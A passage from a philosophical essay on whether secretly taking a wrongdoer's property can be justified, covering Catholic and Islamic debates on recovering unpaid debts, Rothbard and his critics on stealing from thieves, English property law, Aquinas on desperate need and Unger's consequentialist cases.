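Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician and religious writer, had already made fun of the doctrine in the sixth of his *Provincial Letters*, dated 10 April 1656. In the letters, Pascal attacks Jesuit moralists for finding excuses for nearly everything. The sixth has a cheerful Jesuit quote his colleague Étienne Bauny on servants who are unhappy with their pay. Bauny allowed them to take enough of their master's property to bring their wages up to what their work was worth in certain circumstances, such as when poverty had forced them to accept the job and similar servants earned more elsewhere.

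Pascal's narrator replies with the story of John d'Alba, a servant at the Jesuits' college in Paris. In 1647 d'Alba took some pewter plates to make up for his low wages, and the Jesuits had him imprisoned for theft. He defended himself in court with Bauny's maxim. One judge proposed whipping him at the college gate while the hangman burned the Jesuits' writings on theft, but d'Alba disappeared with the plates before anyone could carry this out.

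The narrator has the story second-hand and Pascal tells it as satire, so it is poor evidence about what the Jesuits did. The story is still a good test of the maxim, because employers who taught the maxim would hardly want their own servants to act on it. Pascal's more serious target was the doctrine of "probable opinions", which held that one respected theologian's approval could make an act safe for the conscience. With enough theologians to choose from, a servant could nearly always find one who agreed with him. O'Hare rules this out by requiring that the debt be certain.

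In a decree of 4 March 1679, which also rejected strict mental reservation, the Holy Office under Pope Innocent XI condemned the maxim in a broader form. Catholic Fidelity's *Sources of Catholic Dogma 1100-1200* gives the condemned proposition as saying that servants may secretly steal to make up the difference when they "judge" their work to be worth more than their salary. The decree also condemned the next proposition, that nobody has a serious duty to restore what he took in small thefts, however large the total, so a servant could not avoid that duty by stealing a little at a time.

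Later moralists thought Innocent had left employees some room for secret recovery. According to O'Hare, they generally agreed that a worker may compensate herself if her employer forces her to accept less than a just wage and could not hire anyone else at that pay. She may also do so if he forces her to do work outside her contract. She has no claim if she freely agreed to low pay, or if he hired her only out of pity.

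This is closer to Bauny's view than one might expect, since both allow for a worker who had no real choice. The test of whether others would do the job for the same pay gives her something to check besides her own opinion. But in a town where everyone is desperate, an employer can always find someone to work for next to nothing, so his wages would pass the test even though his workers are the people who most need help. Unpaid wages are a much clearer case than low ones. The employer agreed to the figure himself, so a worker who collects it isn't setting her own price.

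### Hind's husband and the debate over zafar

Islamic jurists discuss the same problem under the name *zafar*, which means taking what one is owed when the chance arises. Much of the debate concerns a report about Hind, the wife of Abu Sufyan. In Hadith Unlocked's version, she told the Prophet Muhammad that her husband was a miser and asked whether she could take his money secretly. He answered that she and her sons could take what was enough for them, "reasonably and fairly."

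The main text against secretly taking back what one is owed is *Sunan Abi Dawud 3534*. In it, a man who keeps accounts for a guardian of orphans says that the orphans cheated the guardian out of 1,000 dirhams. The accountant later gets hold of twice that amount of their property and urges the guardian to take his 1,000 back. The guardian refuses because his father had heard the Prophet say that you should return what people entrust to you and "do not betray him who betrays you."

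According to *Self-Enforcement of Rights* (Haroon, Abrar and Ali, 2025), the schools of Islamic law agree that you may take back your own object from someone who seized it, and that a wife may take maintenance for herself and her children, both without going to a judge. They also agree that nobody may inflict criminal punishments privately, and that you may not take what you are owed before it is due, or while the debtor is promising to pay and trying to.

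Muslim jurists disagree about whether a creditor may secretly take what he is owed when the debtor can pay but won't. The Hanbali school forbids taking anything without the debtor's permission, even when no court can help. One of its arguments is that taking goods of a different kind from the debt is an exchange, which requires both sides to agree. If the creditor takes goods of the same kind, he still chooses which of the debtor's goods will settle the debt, and that choice belongs to the debtor.

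The Hanafi, Maliki and Shafi'i schools allow people to secretly take what they are owed, although the Hanafis require it to be the same kind of property as the debt. According to IslamQA, a website of religious rulings, Abu Hanifa, who founded the Hanafi school, let a creditor take gold for gold and silver for silver, while al-Shafi'i preferred the same kind but accepted something else if the creditor could find nothing better. The website also cites conflicting reports of Malik's view. In one of them, a creditor whose debtor also owes other people may take only a proportionate share, so that all the creditors are treated equally. This limit is a useful addition to the Catholic conditions, because a worker who empties the till of a failing business may be taking money that her colleagues have an equally good claim to.

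The majority replies to the saying about betrayal that someone who collects a real debt betrays nobody. This works for a stranger who comes across the debtor's purse, but it is less convincing for someone who uses access the debtor gave her for another purpose, as the guardian would have done, and as the worker would if she used her storeroom key.

The report about Hind also does not settle the matter for debts in general. Everyone knew that she was married and that a husband must support his family, and neighbours can judge how much a household needs. The online fatwa *Ruling on Secretly Taking One's Due in the Case of Ẓafar* limits the permission to cases like hers, where the basis of the right is obvious. It does not allow an employee whose salary is unpaid to keep 300 riyals of his employer's money that he found. IslamQA, by contrast, allows workers with access to the till to take the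 wages their employer has withheld, provided they take no more than they are owed and run no risk of discovery and punishment.

Haroon and colleagues think the Hanbalis have the better view today, because private collection leads to disputes and disorder. They note that Pakistani law gives ordinary lenders no clear right to collect without a court, but allows milder forms of self-help. A mechanic may hold a car until its owner pays for the repair, though he may not sell it. If one party owes another 1,000,000 rupees and is owed 800,000 in return, they may cancel 800,000 and settle the remaining 200,000. In both cases the debtor knows what is happening and can dispute it.

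### A month's wages

Suppose a worker has a contract and timesheets showing that her employer owes her 600. He has the money and refuses to pay. A court claim would cost her 200, which she wouldn't get back even if she won. She has access to the till and to a laptop that would sell for 600 but cost the firm 900 to replace. She could take 600 in cash, take 800 to cover the court costs as well, or take the laptop.

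| Condition | 600 in cash | 800 in cash | The laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain debt | Met | Met for 600 only | Met |
| No workable legal remedy | Depends on her chances in court | Depends on her chances in court | Depends on her chances in court |
| No more than the debt | Met | Broken by 200 | Met if it sells for 600 or less, or she returns the excess |
| No harm to others, or extra loss to the employer | Met if nobody else gets the blame | Broken, since he loses 200 too much | Broken, since he loses 900 |
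| Return if he pays later | She gives back 600 | She gives back 800 | She gives back the laptop, or can't fully undo the loss if she has sold it |

If she is sure to win and collect, suing leaves her with 400. Losing a third of her wages is unfair, but it isn't out of all proportion to the gain, so by the Catholic standard she should sue. If she has only a one-in-four chance, she would spend 200 to recover an average of 150, so suing makes no financial sense. She breaks even at one in three. IslamQA is a little more lenient because it counts the costs and delays of an incompetent court system as a reason not to use it. Most of al-Shafi'i's followers went further and let a creditor take what she was owed even when a court would help.

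Taking 800 is wrong even if suing is hopeless. The extra 200 would cover court costs that she hasn't paid, because she didn't go to court. If she had already spent 200 on a failed claim, she would have a better argument, but she couldn't be certain that the employer owed her that money. She may keep the other 600, so she has stolen only 200.

Jurists disagree about whether an unpaid employee may secretly take her employer's laptop in place of her wages. The Hanafis would forbid it because a laptop isn't money, and al-Shafi'i would allow it only if she couldn't get at any cash. *The way of taking back unjustly taken money*, a fatwa issued in Algiers in 1997 in answer to a question about unpaid employees, permits taking goods of a different kind from what is owed. If she is owed 600 and sells the laptop for 700, she must give the employer 100. If she sells it for 450, he still owes her 150.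 The fatwa also makes recovery a duty, partly because taking unjust gains away from an oppressor helps him to stop being one, but forbids it if it would do at least as much harm as good.

If she takes the laptop and sells it, the employer loses 900 so that she can recover 600, and his customers' records may be on the machine. She could take cash instead, so she has no good reason to take the laptop.

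So taking the 600 in cash is the only option that can meet every condition, and secrecy makes even that difficult. If the employer transfers her wages the next day, she has to either put 600 back unnoticed or confess. If he accuses the cashier, she has to confess at once.

Taking the money openly avoids both problems, although she may lose her job. In *Kirby v. Foster*, an 1891 American case, a firm had docked its bookkeeper's pay for 50 dollars that had gone missing. When the firm next gave him cash to pay the staff, he kept what he believed he was owed, returned the rest and explained why. His employers tried to take the money from him by force, and Rhode Island's highest court held that they had no right to. Everyone knew who had the 50 dollars and what the argument was about, though the ruling doesn't prove he was entitled to it.

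### When the thief is too strong to sue

Rotengruber (2015), in *Ethical Host, Prudent Host*, considers people who, unlike a worker with timesheets, have almost no chance in court because the thief is a large company or a government. He argues that secret taking may be their only protection. If they insist on staying blameless, they do nothing, and the thief learns that it can keep stealing. Rotengruber suspects that such restraint is often fear of confrontation that only looks like virtue.

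His main example is biopiracy, in which companies patent seeds or medicines that local communities have used for generations and then make claims against the people who developed them. He thinks that before the victims strike back, they must find out whether the company made the product or took it, and whether it acted in bad faith, and they must give it the benefit of the doubt. Secret taking is justified only against an indisputable thief whom the victim cannot resist openly.

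Rotengruber also sees a problem with secret taking. The victim alone decides what is fair, how much she has lost and what she may do about it. Nobody can correct her, and the other side, seeing only that things are disappearing, may reasonably consider itself the victim. Blackstone feared that private force would let the strong "give law to the weak". Secret taking gives the weak a chance, but anyone who feels cheated can do it, including people who are wrong about who cheated whom. Rotengruber thinks the danger is much greater when the target is a state, because everyone depends on its rules.

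His remedy is for the victim to ask family, friends and fellow citizens whether she is recovering a loss or just stealing. This is better than asking nobody, but her friends will mostly have heard her side, and if the company cheated them too, they have the same grievance. The adviser in the 1908 Catholic article is a better check, because that person has no stake in the answer. A check is useful because people tend to judge their own claims too kindly.

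Rotengruber also writes of the victim punishing the thief, which recovery cannot justify, since no debt limits the size of the punishment. Even in his own example, it is hard to say what a farmer could take to make up for a patent on his village's seed. The farmer seems entitled to keep planting the seed he has always saved, regardless of the patent, but doing so takes nothing from the company. If he robs its warehouse instead, there is no fixed sum, like the worker's 600, to limit how much he may take.

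## May a wrongdoer's property be taken to stop harm or to help others?

Unlike the unpaid worker, most people who want to take a wrongdoer's property have no debt to collect, because he has done nothing to them. They may want to stop him from doing harm, to deprive him of things he has no right to, or to give his money to people who need it more. These aims justify taking very different amounts and create different obligations about what to do with the goods afterwards, although talk of Robin Hood tends to treat them as one.

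### Taking the weapon

Suppose the murderer puts his knife down on your table and you throw it over the wall. Hardly anyone would think this wrong. All the theories of liability that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes would let you do far worse to him if nothing else would save your friend. You may take the knife even if he owes you nothing and isn't threatening you, because a stranger may defend a victim too. The main objection to lying to him is that it manipulates what he believes, and taking his knife doesn't do that.

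You could take other things he needs for the crime, such as his car keys. Taking money is harder to justify, because almost all of a wrongdoer's money could pay for some future wrong. The taker has to connect the money to a particular harm that is coming soon. If he has 5,000 in an envelope to pay for a gun this evening, taking the envelope stops him much as taking the gun would. Emptying his savings account because he might one day buy a gun does not meet this condition. The taker also needs a reason not to leave the matter to the police or the bank, who may be able to block a payment without taking anything.

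You don't need to own a murderer's knife to keep it away from him. Aquinas discusses a madman's sword in *Whether restitution must always be made to the person*. If returning something would cause grievous harm, he says, whoever has it should not return it yet, but "must not appropriate it" either. He should keep it until a fitting time or give it to someone who can keep it more securely. Unlike the madman, the murderer is guilty, but in both cases the danger is the reason for holding the weapon, and that reason ends when the danger does.

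An ordinary kitchen knife should therefore go back to the murderer or his family eventually, unless the police need it as evidence. The envelope should go to the police. If you spend the 5,000, you have stolen it, even though you were right to take it.

Sometimes you have to destroy property to stop harm. If the murderer is about to grab a gun back from you, you may throw it in the river, since his interest in owning a gun counts for very little against a life. If the gun belongs to his brother, who knew nothing about the plan, the brother has lost no rights. You may still throw it away as the lesser evil, but he is owed compensation, preferably from the murderer.

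### Rothbard's horse thief

Taking a stolen painting from a retired burglar doesn't defend anyone. Some libertarians, who think that people have very strong property rights and that the state should do little or nothing, believe you may take it anyway, because it was never the burglar's. The American economist Murray Rothbard argued for this in his essay "Confiscation and the Homestead Principle", published in The Libertarian Forum (1969), a newsletter he edited. He imagines that A steals B's horse and C then takes it from A. Rothbard denies that C is a thief, and thinks C deserves applause for depriving a criminal of what he stole. He thinks it would be better still if C returned the horse to B, but that even if C keeps it, the horse is "far more justly in C's hands" than in A's.

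Rothbard mainly wanted to apply this to the state. He regarded taxation as theft and the state as a gang living off it. Its victims include every taxpayer, and nobody can work out what each has lost. He therefore suggested that ownership should often go to the people already using the property, provided they had no part in the state's crimes. Libertarians call this homesteading, after the idea that a person comes to own an unowned thing by occupying and working on it.

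Rothbard would have given state universities to their students ahead of their professors, because the students had paid something towards them while the professors had lived off state funds. He would have treated Columbia University the same way, because nearly two-thirds of its income came from the government. He also wanted to confiscate the arms manufacturer General Dynamics. He proposed that an organisation getting half its revenue from the government should count as largely public, but thought Dow Chemical could not be excused for making napalm, however small the government's share of its revenue.

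The argument gets weaker as the victims get harder to find. A taxpayer a hundred miles away also paid for the university, but would get nothing because he doesn't study there. Rothbard mentioned giving every taxpayer a share, which seems fairer. His best example is the freed American slaves, who had worked the plantations themselves and received neither land nor reparations. He noted that people could often still identify the old plantations and the slaves' descendants. This case is close to victims recovering what a wrongdoer owes them, so it doesn't depend on the claim that anyone may take from a thief.

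Rothbard also defended a narrower rule. In a passage quoted by Kinsella (2010), he says that existing landowners have a full moral right to their land unless victims or their heirs can present an "authenticated, demonstrable, and specific claim" to it. Kinsella (2014) contrasts the two positions in *Rothbard on the Original Sin in Land Titles 1969 vs 1974*. The narrower rule is about land that was unjustly acquired in the past and whose present owner may be innocent, so Rothbard need not have changed his mind about a thief who still holds what he stole.

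### Should a stranger take the horse?

Thommesen, in *Stealing from Thieves*, starts from the same principle as Rothbard, that aggression against other people or their property is forbidden, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Thommesen argues that if A steals B's horse, it still belongs to B, so C has no more right to take it from A than from B's own stable. Only B, or someone acting for B, may take it back.

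Thommesen also gives practical reasons for C not to take the horse. If anyone could take stolen goods, thieves would keep stealing them from one another. C might be mistaken, since B may have lent A the horse. Even if C means to return it, he will look like the thief if the police stop him on the way. Thommesen thinks C should tell B or the police what he has seen. He applies the same rule to governments. You may not take office supplies from city hall, but if the police have confiscated your car without justification, you may take it back from their pound. If a stranger gets it out for you, he must give it to you.

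Block (2023), in *Rejoinder to Thommesen on “Stealing” from Thieves*, defends Rothbard. He complains that Thommesen assumes what he has to prove by calling it stealing when C takes the horse that A stole from B. Block compares C to someone who frees a slave. His main challenge is to ask whether A or C should keep the horse if B can't possibly get it back. He thinks anyone else deserves it more than A, because only A stole it from B, and that C at worst has something that isn't his.

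A referee for the journal objected that libertarian rights are either respected or violated, so while B is without his horse it makes no difference who has it. Block replied that injustice comes in degrees, since stealing 100 dollars is worse than stealing 5. His example shows that some thefts are worse than others, but not that B is better off when the horse changes hands. Still, Block seems right about the narrow question, since it is hard to feel sorry that A has lost the horse if B can never have it back.

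But Block's question leaves out the main objection to C. B could usually get the horse back, and each time it changes hands he is less likely to find it. Also, if everyone except A has a better claim than A, it is unclear why C's claim should be better than that of the next person who wants the horse. A may have no complaint against C, but B does. Kant similarly thought that a lie could be wrong even though the murderer had no complaint.

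Block's other examples support different conclusions. Someone who frees a slave gives her back control of her own life, which is more like returning the horse to B than like keeping it. Block also describes a German who breaks into a Nazi military warehouse in 1943, carries off what he can and burns the rest. That man is a hero because he is disarming an army, and he would be just as much of one if the Nazis had bought every rifle with honestly acquired money.

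If C takes the horse to return it, he has a much better case. Thommesen's concession that C may be justified if he knows whose horse it is is more convincing than the conclusion that people should leave alone anything they don't own. Aquinas, in *The Summa Theologica*, says that someone who picks up lost property to return it is not a thief. Similarly, if A is about to sell the horse abroad and C can't reach B in time, C does B a favour by taking it.

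### Why the law protects a thief's possession

English law differs from Block's view of who has the better claim. The starting point is *Armory v Delamirie*, a 1722 decision of the Court of King's Bench. A chimney sweeper's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where the apprentice pretended to weigh it and removed the stones. The boy refused the goldsmith's offer of three halfpence. The court held that a finder may keep a jewel against everyone except its rightful owner, so the boy could sue the goldsmith.

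The boy had done nothing dishonest, but in *Costello v Derbyshire Constabulary* (2001), the England and Wales Court of Appeal gave similar protection to a man who knew he had a stolen car. The police had seized the Ford Escort from Costello in 1996. Someone had ground off its engine number and welded in a new identification number, and a kit for disguising stolen cars was under the back seat. But the police couldn't find the true owner and no longer had legal power to keep the car. The court ordered them to return it to Costello and pay him damages for keeping it too long.

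The judges had good reasons for this. They quoted an earlier judge's fear of a "free-for-all in which the physically weakest would go to the wall". They also followed a case in which the police had to return suspected drug money because no court had convicted the people they took it from. The judges in that case thought a public authority should not take people's property unless a statute allows it.

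However, the police can sometimes keep what they seize if they have proper authority. In an 1863 case discussed in the Costello judgment, tallow melted in a warehouse fire and ran through the sewers into the river. A man with no right to it collected some and sold it. A magistrate ordered the police to hold the tallow, and the buyer could not get it back. The court also accepted that the police need not return a gun or drugs to someone who may not lawfully have them, much as you need not return the murderer's gun.

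In law, then, a thief has a better claim to the goods than a stranger who takes them from him, and the stranger commits theft. The legal rule depends on who had the goods first, while Block's view depends on who stole them from their owner. The rule does not show that A would have a moral complaint against C, since it must also cover people who are mistaken or lying about who the thief is. But such mistakes and lies are a good reason to leave confiscation to courts.

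Aquinas took a similar view when he answered the argument that anyone may rob unbelievers because the law had ordered them to forfeit their goods. He said that public authorities could take the goods by force, but private people could not. The forfeiture, which few modern readers would accept, shows that a whole society can be wrong about who holds property unjustly. That is a reason to limit what governments may confiscate, and a stronger reason not to let private people do the confiscating.

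### Robin Hood and the unjust system

Robin Hood did not just return purses to the people who had lost them. Von Platz (2016), in *Robin Hood Justice*, argues that he was correcting the effects of an unjust system. In the legend, Prince John rules England while King Richard is away. He outlaws wealthy men so that he can seize their estates, and sells offices to followers who squeeze the money out of the peasants. The argument goes roughly like this:

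1. Whether a distribution of wealth is just depends partly on how it came about.
2. Some distributions result from systemic injustice, which usually means unjust institutions and rules, such as a law that stops a group of people from owning property.
3. Those distributions are unjust for that reason, even if the institutions have since become just.
4. Whoever is in a position to correct an unjust distribution should do so. Usually this is the government.
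5. Taking from the rich and giving to the poor is one way to do it.

Von Platz explains the third step by changing the legend. If Richard comes home and restores just laws, the peasants are still poor because of John, so they still have a complaint. If Richard had never left and the peasants had become equally poor for other reasons, they would not have this particular complaint. Von Platz thinks the argument applies to the United States, where slavery, the oppression of women and the mistreatment of Native Americans still affect who has what. He suggests correcting this through progressive taxes on income, wealth and inheritance.

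Some philosophers reject the first step because they think only the present distribution matters. Leif Wenar asks whether anyone would insist on reparations for slavery if black and white Americans were now equal in wealth, power and prospects. Von Platz replies that his principle would not apply, because the distribution would no longer be a product of slavery. He adds that if Betty robs Abe and they end up equally rich, even an egalitarian can say that Abe should get his things back. That seems right, and it is hard to explain if only the present distribution matters.

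Von Platz does not think his argument permits private robbery where a legitimate political system offers adequate legal ways to bring about change. He thinks this is why Robin gives up being an outlaw when Richard returns. Von Platz doesn't define "adequate", so a modern Robin Hood could say that a parliament which has ignored the poor for thirty years doesn't offer adequate legal ways to bring about change.

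Even so, the argument supports a tax much better than it supports theft, because it concerns the whole distribution of wealth, not what particular people have done. Von Platz accepts that a correction may take money from rich people who never benefited from the injustice. A tax can do this fairly by treating everyone with the same wealth alike. A thief picks one house, can't tell how much of the owner's fortune comes from injustice, and may rob someone another thief has already robbed. Under Prince John there was no fair tax to wait for, so correcting the injustice imperfectly through theft may have been better than not correcting it at all.

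The argument also gives no special reason to rob wrongdoers, because it applies equally to a swindler and an honest surgeon with the same amount of money. Someone who robs the swindler because he is a swindler needs a different argument.

### May a stranger enforce a duty to give?

Taking money from rich people to help the poor might be justified if the rich have an enforceable duty to help, because the taker would only be making them do what they should have done anyway. Fabre's theory includes a similar idea, since it allows you to deceive an honest neighbour who has an enforceable duty to put up with it. But not every duty may be enforced. For example, a man's neighbours may not drag him to the hospital even if he has a duty to visit his sick mother there.

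A duty to give also usually leaves the giver some choice. Suppose a rich woman ought to give away a tenth of her income and plans to give it to a hospital abroad. A stranger who takes the money for a local shelter replaces her choice with his own rather than making her do her duty. Aquinas argues for leaving the choice to her. He says that many people are in need and the same goods can't help them all, so "each one is entrusted with the stewardship of his own things".

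Bierson and Sigourney (2023) hold in *Famine, Affluence, and Aquinas* that this protects an owner only while he is willing to distribute what he doesn't need. If he refuses, someone who needs the loaf may take it. This gives some support to private enforcement against misers. But the owner's refusal doesn't allow a well-fed person to keep the loaf, which still has to go to someone who is hungry.

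Private enforcement becomes much more alarming if the duty to give is very demanding. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks we should prevent great suffering whenever we can without sacrificing anything nearly as important. If any stranger could enforce that duty by stealing, few people in rich countries could count on keeping much of what they own. With a tax, people can at least know in advance how much they have to pay. Peter Unger has argued that stealing to save lives can be right, but his argument depends on consequences, not on a stranger's authority to enforce duties.

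### Taking in desperate need

If someone is in imminent danger and nothing else will help, Aquinas allows him to take what he needs from another person, openly or secretly. The owner need not have done anything wrong. Aquinas argues that material things exist to meet human needs, and that the division of property by human law can't override that purpose. He concludes that such taking is not theft, because what a person takes to stay alive "becomes his own property by reason of that need". He also allows people to take things for a neighbour in similar need.

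Bierson and Sigourney defend Aquinas's claim that this is not theft. In each of their cases your child will die without a medicine, and there is only one dose:

- Grushenka owns the medicine and won't part with it, but only likes looking at it. You may take it.
- You own the medicine, and your neighbour Nikolay's child needs it too. You may give it to your own child.
- Nikolay owns it, and his child needs it. You may not take it.
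- You own it, but your child is allergic to it and also needs an antihistamine, which Grushenka collects for pleasure. You may take the antihistamine, even though Nikolay's child could otherwise have had the medicine.

Taking Nikolay's medicine and taking Grushenka's antihistamine both infringe someone's property rights, and in both cases Nikolay's child dies so that yours can live. If we only added up the reasons for and against, the two acts would be equally wrong.

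Bierson and Sigourney also reject the idea that taking Nikolay's medicine is wrong simply because it causes his child's death. Suppose your friend Katerina plans to give her only dose to Nikolay, but would give it to you if she knew your child was ill. You may tell her, even though Nikolay's child will die, but you may not steal the dose from her house. They conclude that owners have no right to withhold things they don't need from people who desperately need them.

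The cases show that it matters a great deal whether the owner needs the thing, but they leave open whether taking Grushenka's medicine is theft. Perhaps she keeps her right to the medicine, but the right is weak because she has no real use for it, so your child's life outweighs that right. Nikolay's right is stronger because his child depends on the medicine. This view explains all the cases. It also explains why you should pay Grushenka afterwards if you can, which would be puzzling if the medicine had become yours. On either view, she shouldn't fight you for it. According to Catholic Answers's article on self-defence, a starving man who snatches a meal is not an unjust aggressor, so nobody may use force against him.

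Another difficulty is that nobody has said exactly what counts as need. Bierson and Sigourney admit some discomfort about this and don't decide what to say about a chronic but much less serious disease. The vagueness is dangerous because people who take things in an emergency have to judge their own need.

An owner's wrongdoing makes very little difference to any of this. You could take Grushenka's medicine while she was away even if she had never heard of your child. If Nikolay were a swindler, his child would still need the medicine, so you would still have to leave it alone. Guilt might matter if a starving man could take spare bread from either a swindler or an honest man. He should probably take it from the swindler. But this argument doesn't justify stealing from anyone if you are not in desperate need.

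### Who should get the cheating lender's money?

Suppose the lender overcharged 2,000 borrowers by 300 each, or 600,000 in all, and the clerk could secretly move 60,000 of it. The lender has stopped cheating people, so taking the money would not prevent any harm. If he were about to spend it on the same scheme in another town, the clerk might be justified in blocking the payment, but that would not make the money hers.

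The borrowers have the best claim. The lender owes them 300 each, although they can't identify particular banknotes as theirs, as B can identify his horse, because the lender has mixed their money with his other earnings. Locke thought that others could help an injured person collect, so the clerk could collect the debt for the borrowers, under the same conditions as a worker who secretly collects her own wages.

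She should also ask the borrowers first if she can. They may not want secret payments of 30 each, especially if the payments could spoil a lawsuit for the full 300. The lender's records may be worth more to them than anything she could transfer, since the records could help prove that he owes them 600,000.

If she transfers the 60,000 and divides it equally, each borrower gets 30 and the lender still owes each 270. If she keeps 6,000 for her trouble, each borrower gets only 27. Unless they agreed to pay her, she has taken 3 from each of 2,000 people whom the lender had already cheated. Block might say the 6,000 is still in better hands than the lender's, but his comparison assumes the money can't reach its owners, and here it can. She shouldn't give the money to a children's hospital either. Aquinas says we should not repay our benefactors with what belongs to other people, and the same surely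 applies to being generous to strangers.

Desperate need is an exception. If the clerk's child will die without a medicine that costs 500, and the clerk has no other way to get it, she may take 500 that the lender doesn't need, just as she could from an honest employer. She may not take money that a borrower needs for his own sick child.

Suppose the clerk can't trace 500 of the borrowers, whose share comes to 15,000. Aquinas says that anyone who owes restitution must look carefully for the person owed, pay the heirs if he is dead, and give the money as alms if nobody knows who he is. He does not allow the holder to keep it. The clerk might do better to divide the 15,000 among the other 1,500 borrowers, because the lender still owes them money. Each would get another 10, though she should first wait a reasonable time in case the missing borrowers turn up.

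If she can't trace any of the borrowers, she can't claim to be collecting for them and should leave the money for a court to deal with. If she has already taken it and can't safely hand it to a court, she should give it to a charity that helps people in debt. Keeping it would give her a financial reason to decide that the victims couldn't be found.

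## Do good consequences justify lying and stealing?

The clerk might think that she is justified in moving the 60,000 if doing so would do more good than harm, whoever owns the money. Act consequentialists agree. They hold that an act is right if no available alternative would have better results, counting everyone's interests equally, and they give lying and stealing no special status.

On this view, the lie to the murderer is right because it saves a life and does almost no harm. This is a simple explanation of what most people already believe, but the murderer's guilt plays no part in it. Lying to an honest neighbour who would give your friend away is right for the same reason, and you owe her an explanation only if explaining would do some good.

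The target's guilt can still matter by changing the effects of the theft. Robbing a swindler may stop his next swindle or discourage other swindlers, while robbing an honest surgeon does neither. But the effects can also favour robbing the surgeon, since the swindler may be more likely to catch the thief and may recover his loss by cheating his customers more. If people defend stealing from wrongdoers only by its results, their argument implies that stealing from anyone else is just as acceptable when the results are as good, which they rarely mean.

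The economist Bryan Caplan thinks you may steal from Bill Gates to pay for surgery that has a good chance of saving your child's life. In Bet On It's *When It's Alright to Steal from Bill Gates*, he answers a critic who points out that 100 million poor people in India could each hold off starvation for a year or more with 1,000 dollars. If they may all steal that much from Gates, they may take 100 billion dollars and wipe out his fortune. This is a problem for anyone who thinks only a rare emergency can override Gates's right to his money. An act consequentialist would strongly approve of the thefts, unless they did so much damage to business and investment that more people starved later.

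### Adding desert

A consequentialist can make guilt matter directly by saying that an outcome is better when people get what they deserve. The British philosopher W. D. Ross, who was not a consequentialist, compared two worlds containing equal amounts of virtue, vice and pleasure. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the other, the reverse is true. He thought the first was clearly better. The American philosopher Fred Feldman has developed a consequentialist theory in which the value of a pleasure or pain depends partly on whether the person deserves it.

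With this change, the cheating lender's loss counts for less than an honest lender's, and perhaps for nothing. That is closer to what people ordinarily think, but it has some odd results. If it is good in itself for the lender to lose money, then burning his money improves the world a little even though no borrower gets any of it. Desert also depends on more than the wrong at hand. A doctor who has saved hundreds of lives may, on the whole, deserve a happy life, but if she comes to the door with a knife, you should lie to her as readily as to anyone else.

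Desert also does not give innocent people a right that others must respect. It only makes their losses count for more than a wrongdoer's, so a large enough benefit would still justify robbing them.

### Unger's yacht and account

In *Living High and Letting Die*, Unger (1996) argues that lying and stealing to prevent serious suffering can be good even when the person lied to or stolen from has done nothing wrong. He compares two cases. In one, you work on a billionaire's waterfront estate and see a woman drowning as a hurricane approaches. You take his yacht without permission and save her, but the repairs cost him over a million dollars. In the other, you are an accountant and secretly move a million dollars from a billionaire's account to UNICEF. The billionaire never notices, and the money saves ten thousand children who would otherwise have died within months.

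Most people approve of taking the yacht and disapprove of taking the money. Unger thinks that is a mistake, since the second act costs about as much and saves ten thousand times as many lives. He goes through the differences that might explain it and tests each with another case:

- Perhaps the accountant steals, while the yacht's taker only borrows. But people approve of picking a tycoon's pocket for an antique key that is needed to defuse a bomb, and that is stealing.
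- Perhaps the fraud and secrecy make the difference. But people approve when the rescuer gets a yacht by tricking a guard and forging the owner's signature. They disapprove when a student with no professional duties to the billionaire moves the million and announces it publicly.
- Perhaps it is worse to take money than to take a thing and use it directly. But people approve of writing an unauthorised cheque to hire a rescue boat. They disapprove of secretly sailing the yacht to a poor country to ferry supplies, though that would save hundreds.

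Unger's own explanation is what he calls futility thinking. When we know that a huge number of people will die whatever we do, saving some of them seems like taking a drop from the sea, and we stop seeing a strong reason to do it. We don't think this way when we see a woman drowning in front of us. Unger illustrates futility thinking with a remote Amazon village where ten people will die of a curable disease unless you steal a million dollars to get them medicine. Most people approve of the theft. They still approve if there are three such villages and you can save the people in only one. If there are three hundred villages, so that nearly 3,000 others will die anyway, most disapprove, although the theft would still save ten people.

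Unger concludes that it is good to lie, cheat, break promises or steal when that is needed to reduce the serious suffering of people who are "innocent enough". The thefts he has in mind cause the owner far less than a serious loss, and he calls them good but not obligatory. His argument never relies on the owner being guilty of anything. Unger also thinks it matters very little whether a wrongdoer caused the trouble. If you can save either ten people from a hired killer or eleven from a rockslide, he says, you should save the eleven.

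The philosopher David Lewis (1996), in *Illusory Innocence?*, points out that the case for saving one distant child applies equally to the next, and the next. By this reasoning, you would have to give away everything you don't need to survive, then devote yourself to making more, and hand over whatever you could "beg, borrow or steal". Lewis found the life of a ruthless money-grubber working for distant children repellent. He thought it more credible that the argument had a flaw he couldn't find than that ordinary morality required such a life. This is a strong objection to a duty to steal, but a weaker one to Unger's claim about the accountant, because a theft can be good without everyone being obliged to commit thefts like it.

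Unger had noticed that we see some people as sharing a situation and everyone else as outside it, and he considered this a distortion. Lewis also suggested that the flaw in Unger's argument might lie here, because this grouping may be a central part of the ordinary morality Unger says he is describing. If so, the person who takes the yacht and the drowning woman share an emergency, while the accountant and the children do not.

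The village cases count against this reply, since it is hard to believe that a theft that saves ten people becomes wrong because there are others whom nobody can save. But the cases show only that our reactions are inconsistent. Someone could make them consistent by deciding that stealing for the single village was wrong too, and Unger needs a further argument to rule that out.

The last chapter of Unger's book raises a different problem. He argues there that whether it is correct to call an act wrong depends on the context of discussion. As Feldman (1998) points out in *Review of Peter Unger, Living High and Letting Die*, Unger admits that in ordinary contexts it is "perfectly correct" to say we have no obligations to distant children. That seems to undermine the previous six chapters. It may also mean that someone who calls the accountant a wrongdoer in ordinary conversation is correct.

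### Adding up the clerk's transfer

Unger stipulates that his accountant will never be caught and knows exactly what the money will do. The clerk knows neither. Suppose she plans to send the cheated borrowers 60,000 and keep nothing. She might estimate the value of doing so like this:

*Value = expected benefit − expected harm if the lender is innocent − expected harm to bystanders − expected cost of exposure and lost trust*

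Let one point be the good that 1,000 does when shared among the borrowers, so the full 60,000 is worth 60 points. There is a 20% chance that someone exposes the clerk and the bank reverses the payments, so the expected benefit is 48. Suppose the lender is 90% likely to be guilty. He is rich, so losing the money would harm him by only 25 points, and if that harm counts only when he is innocent, the expected harm is 2 (25 × 10% × 80%). There is a 25% chance that he makes up the loss by dismissing a cleaner, which would harm her by 40 points, so the expected harm to her is 10. Exposure would do 100 points of harm, because the clerk would lose her job and face prosecution, and other lenders would trust their staff less. At a 20% chance, the expected harm from exposure is 20.

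The total is 16, so the transfer looks worthwhile. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption.

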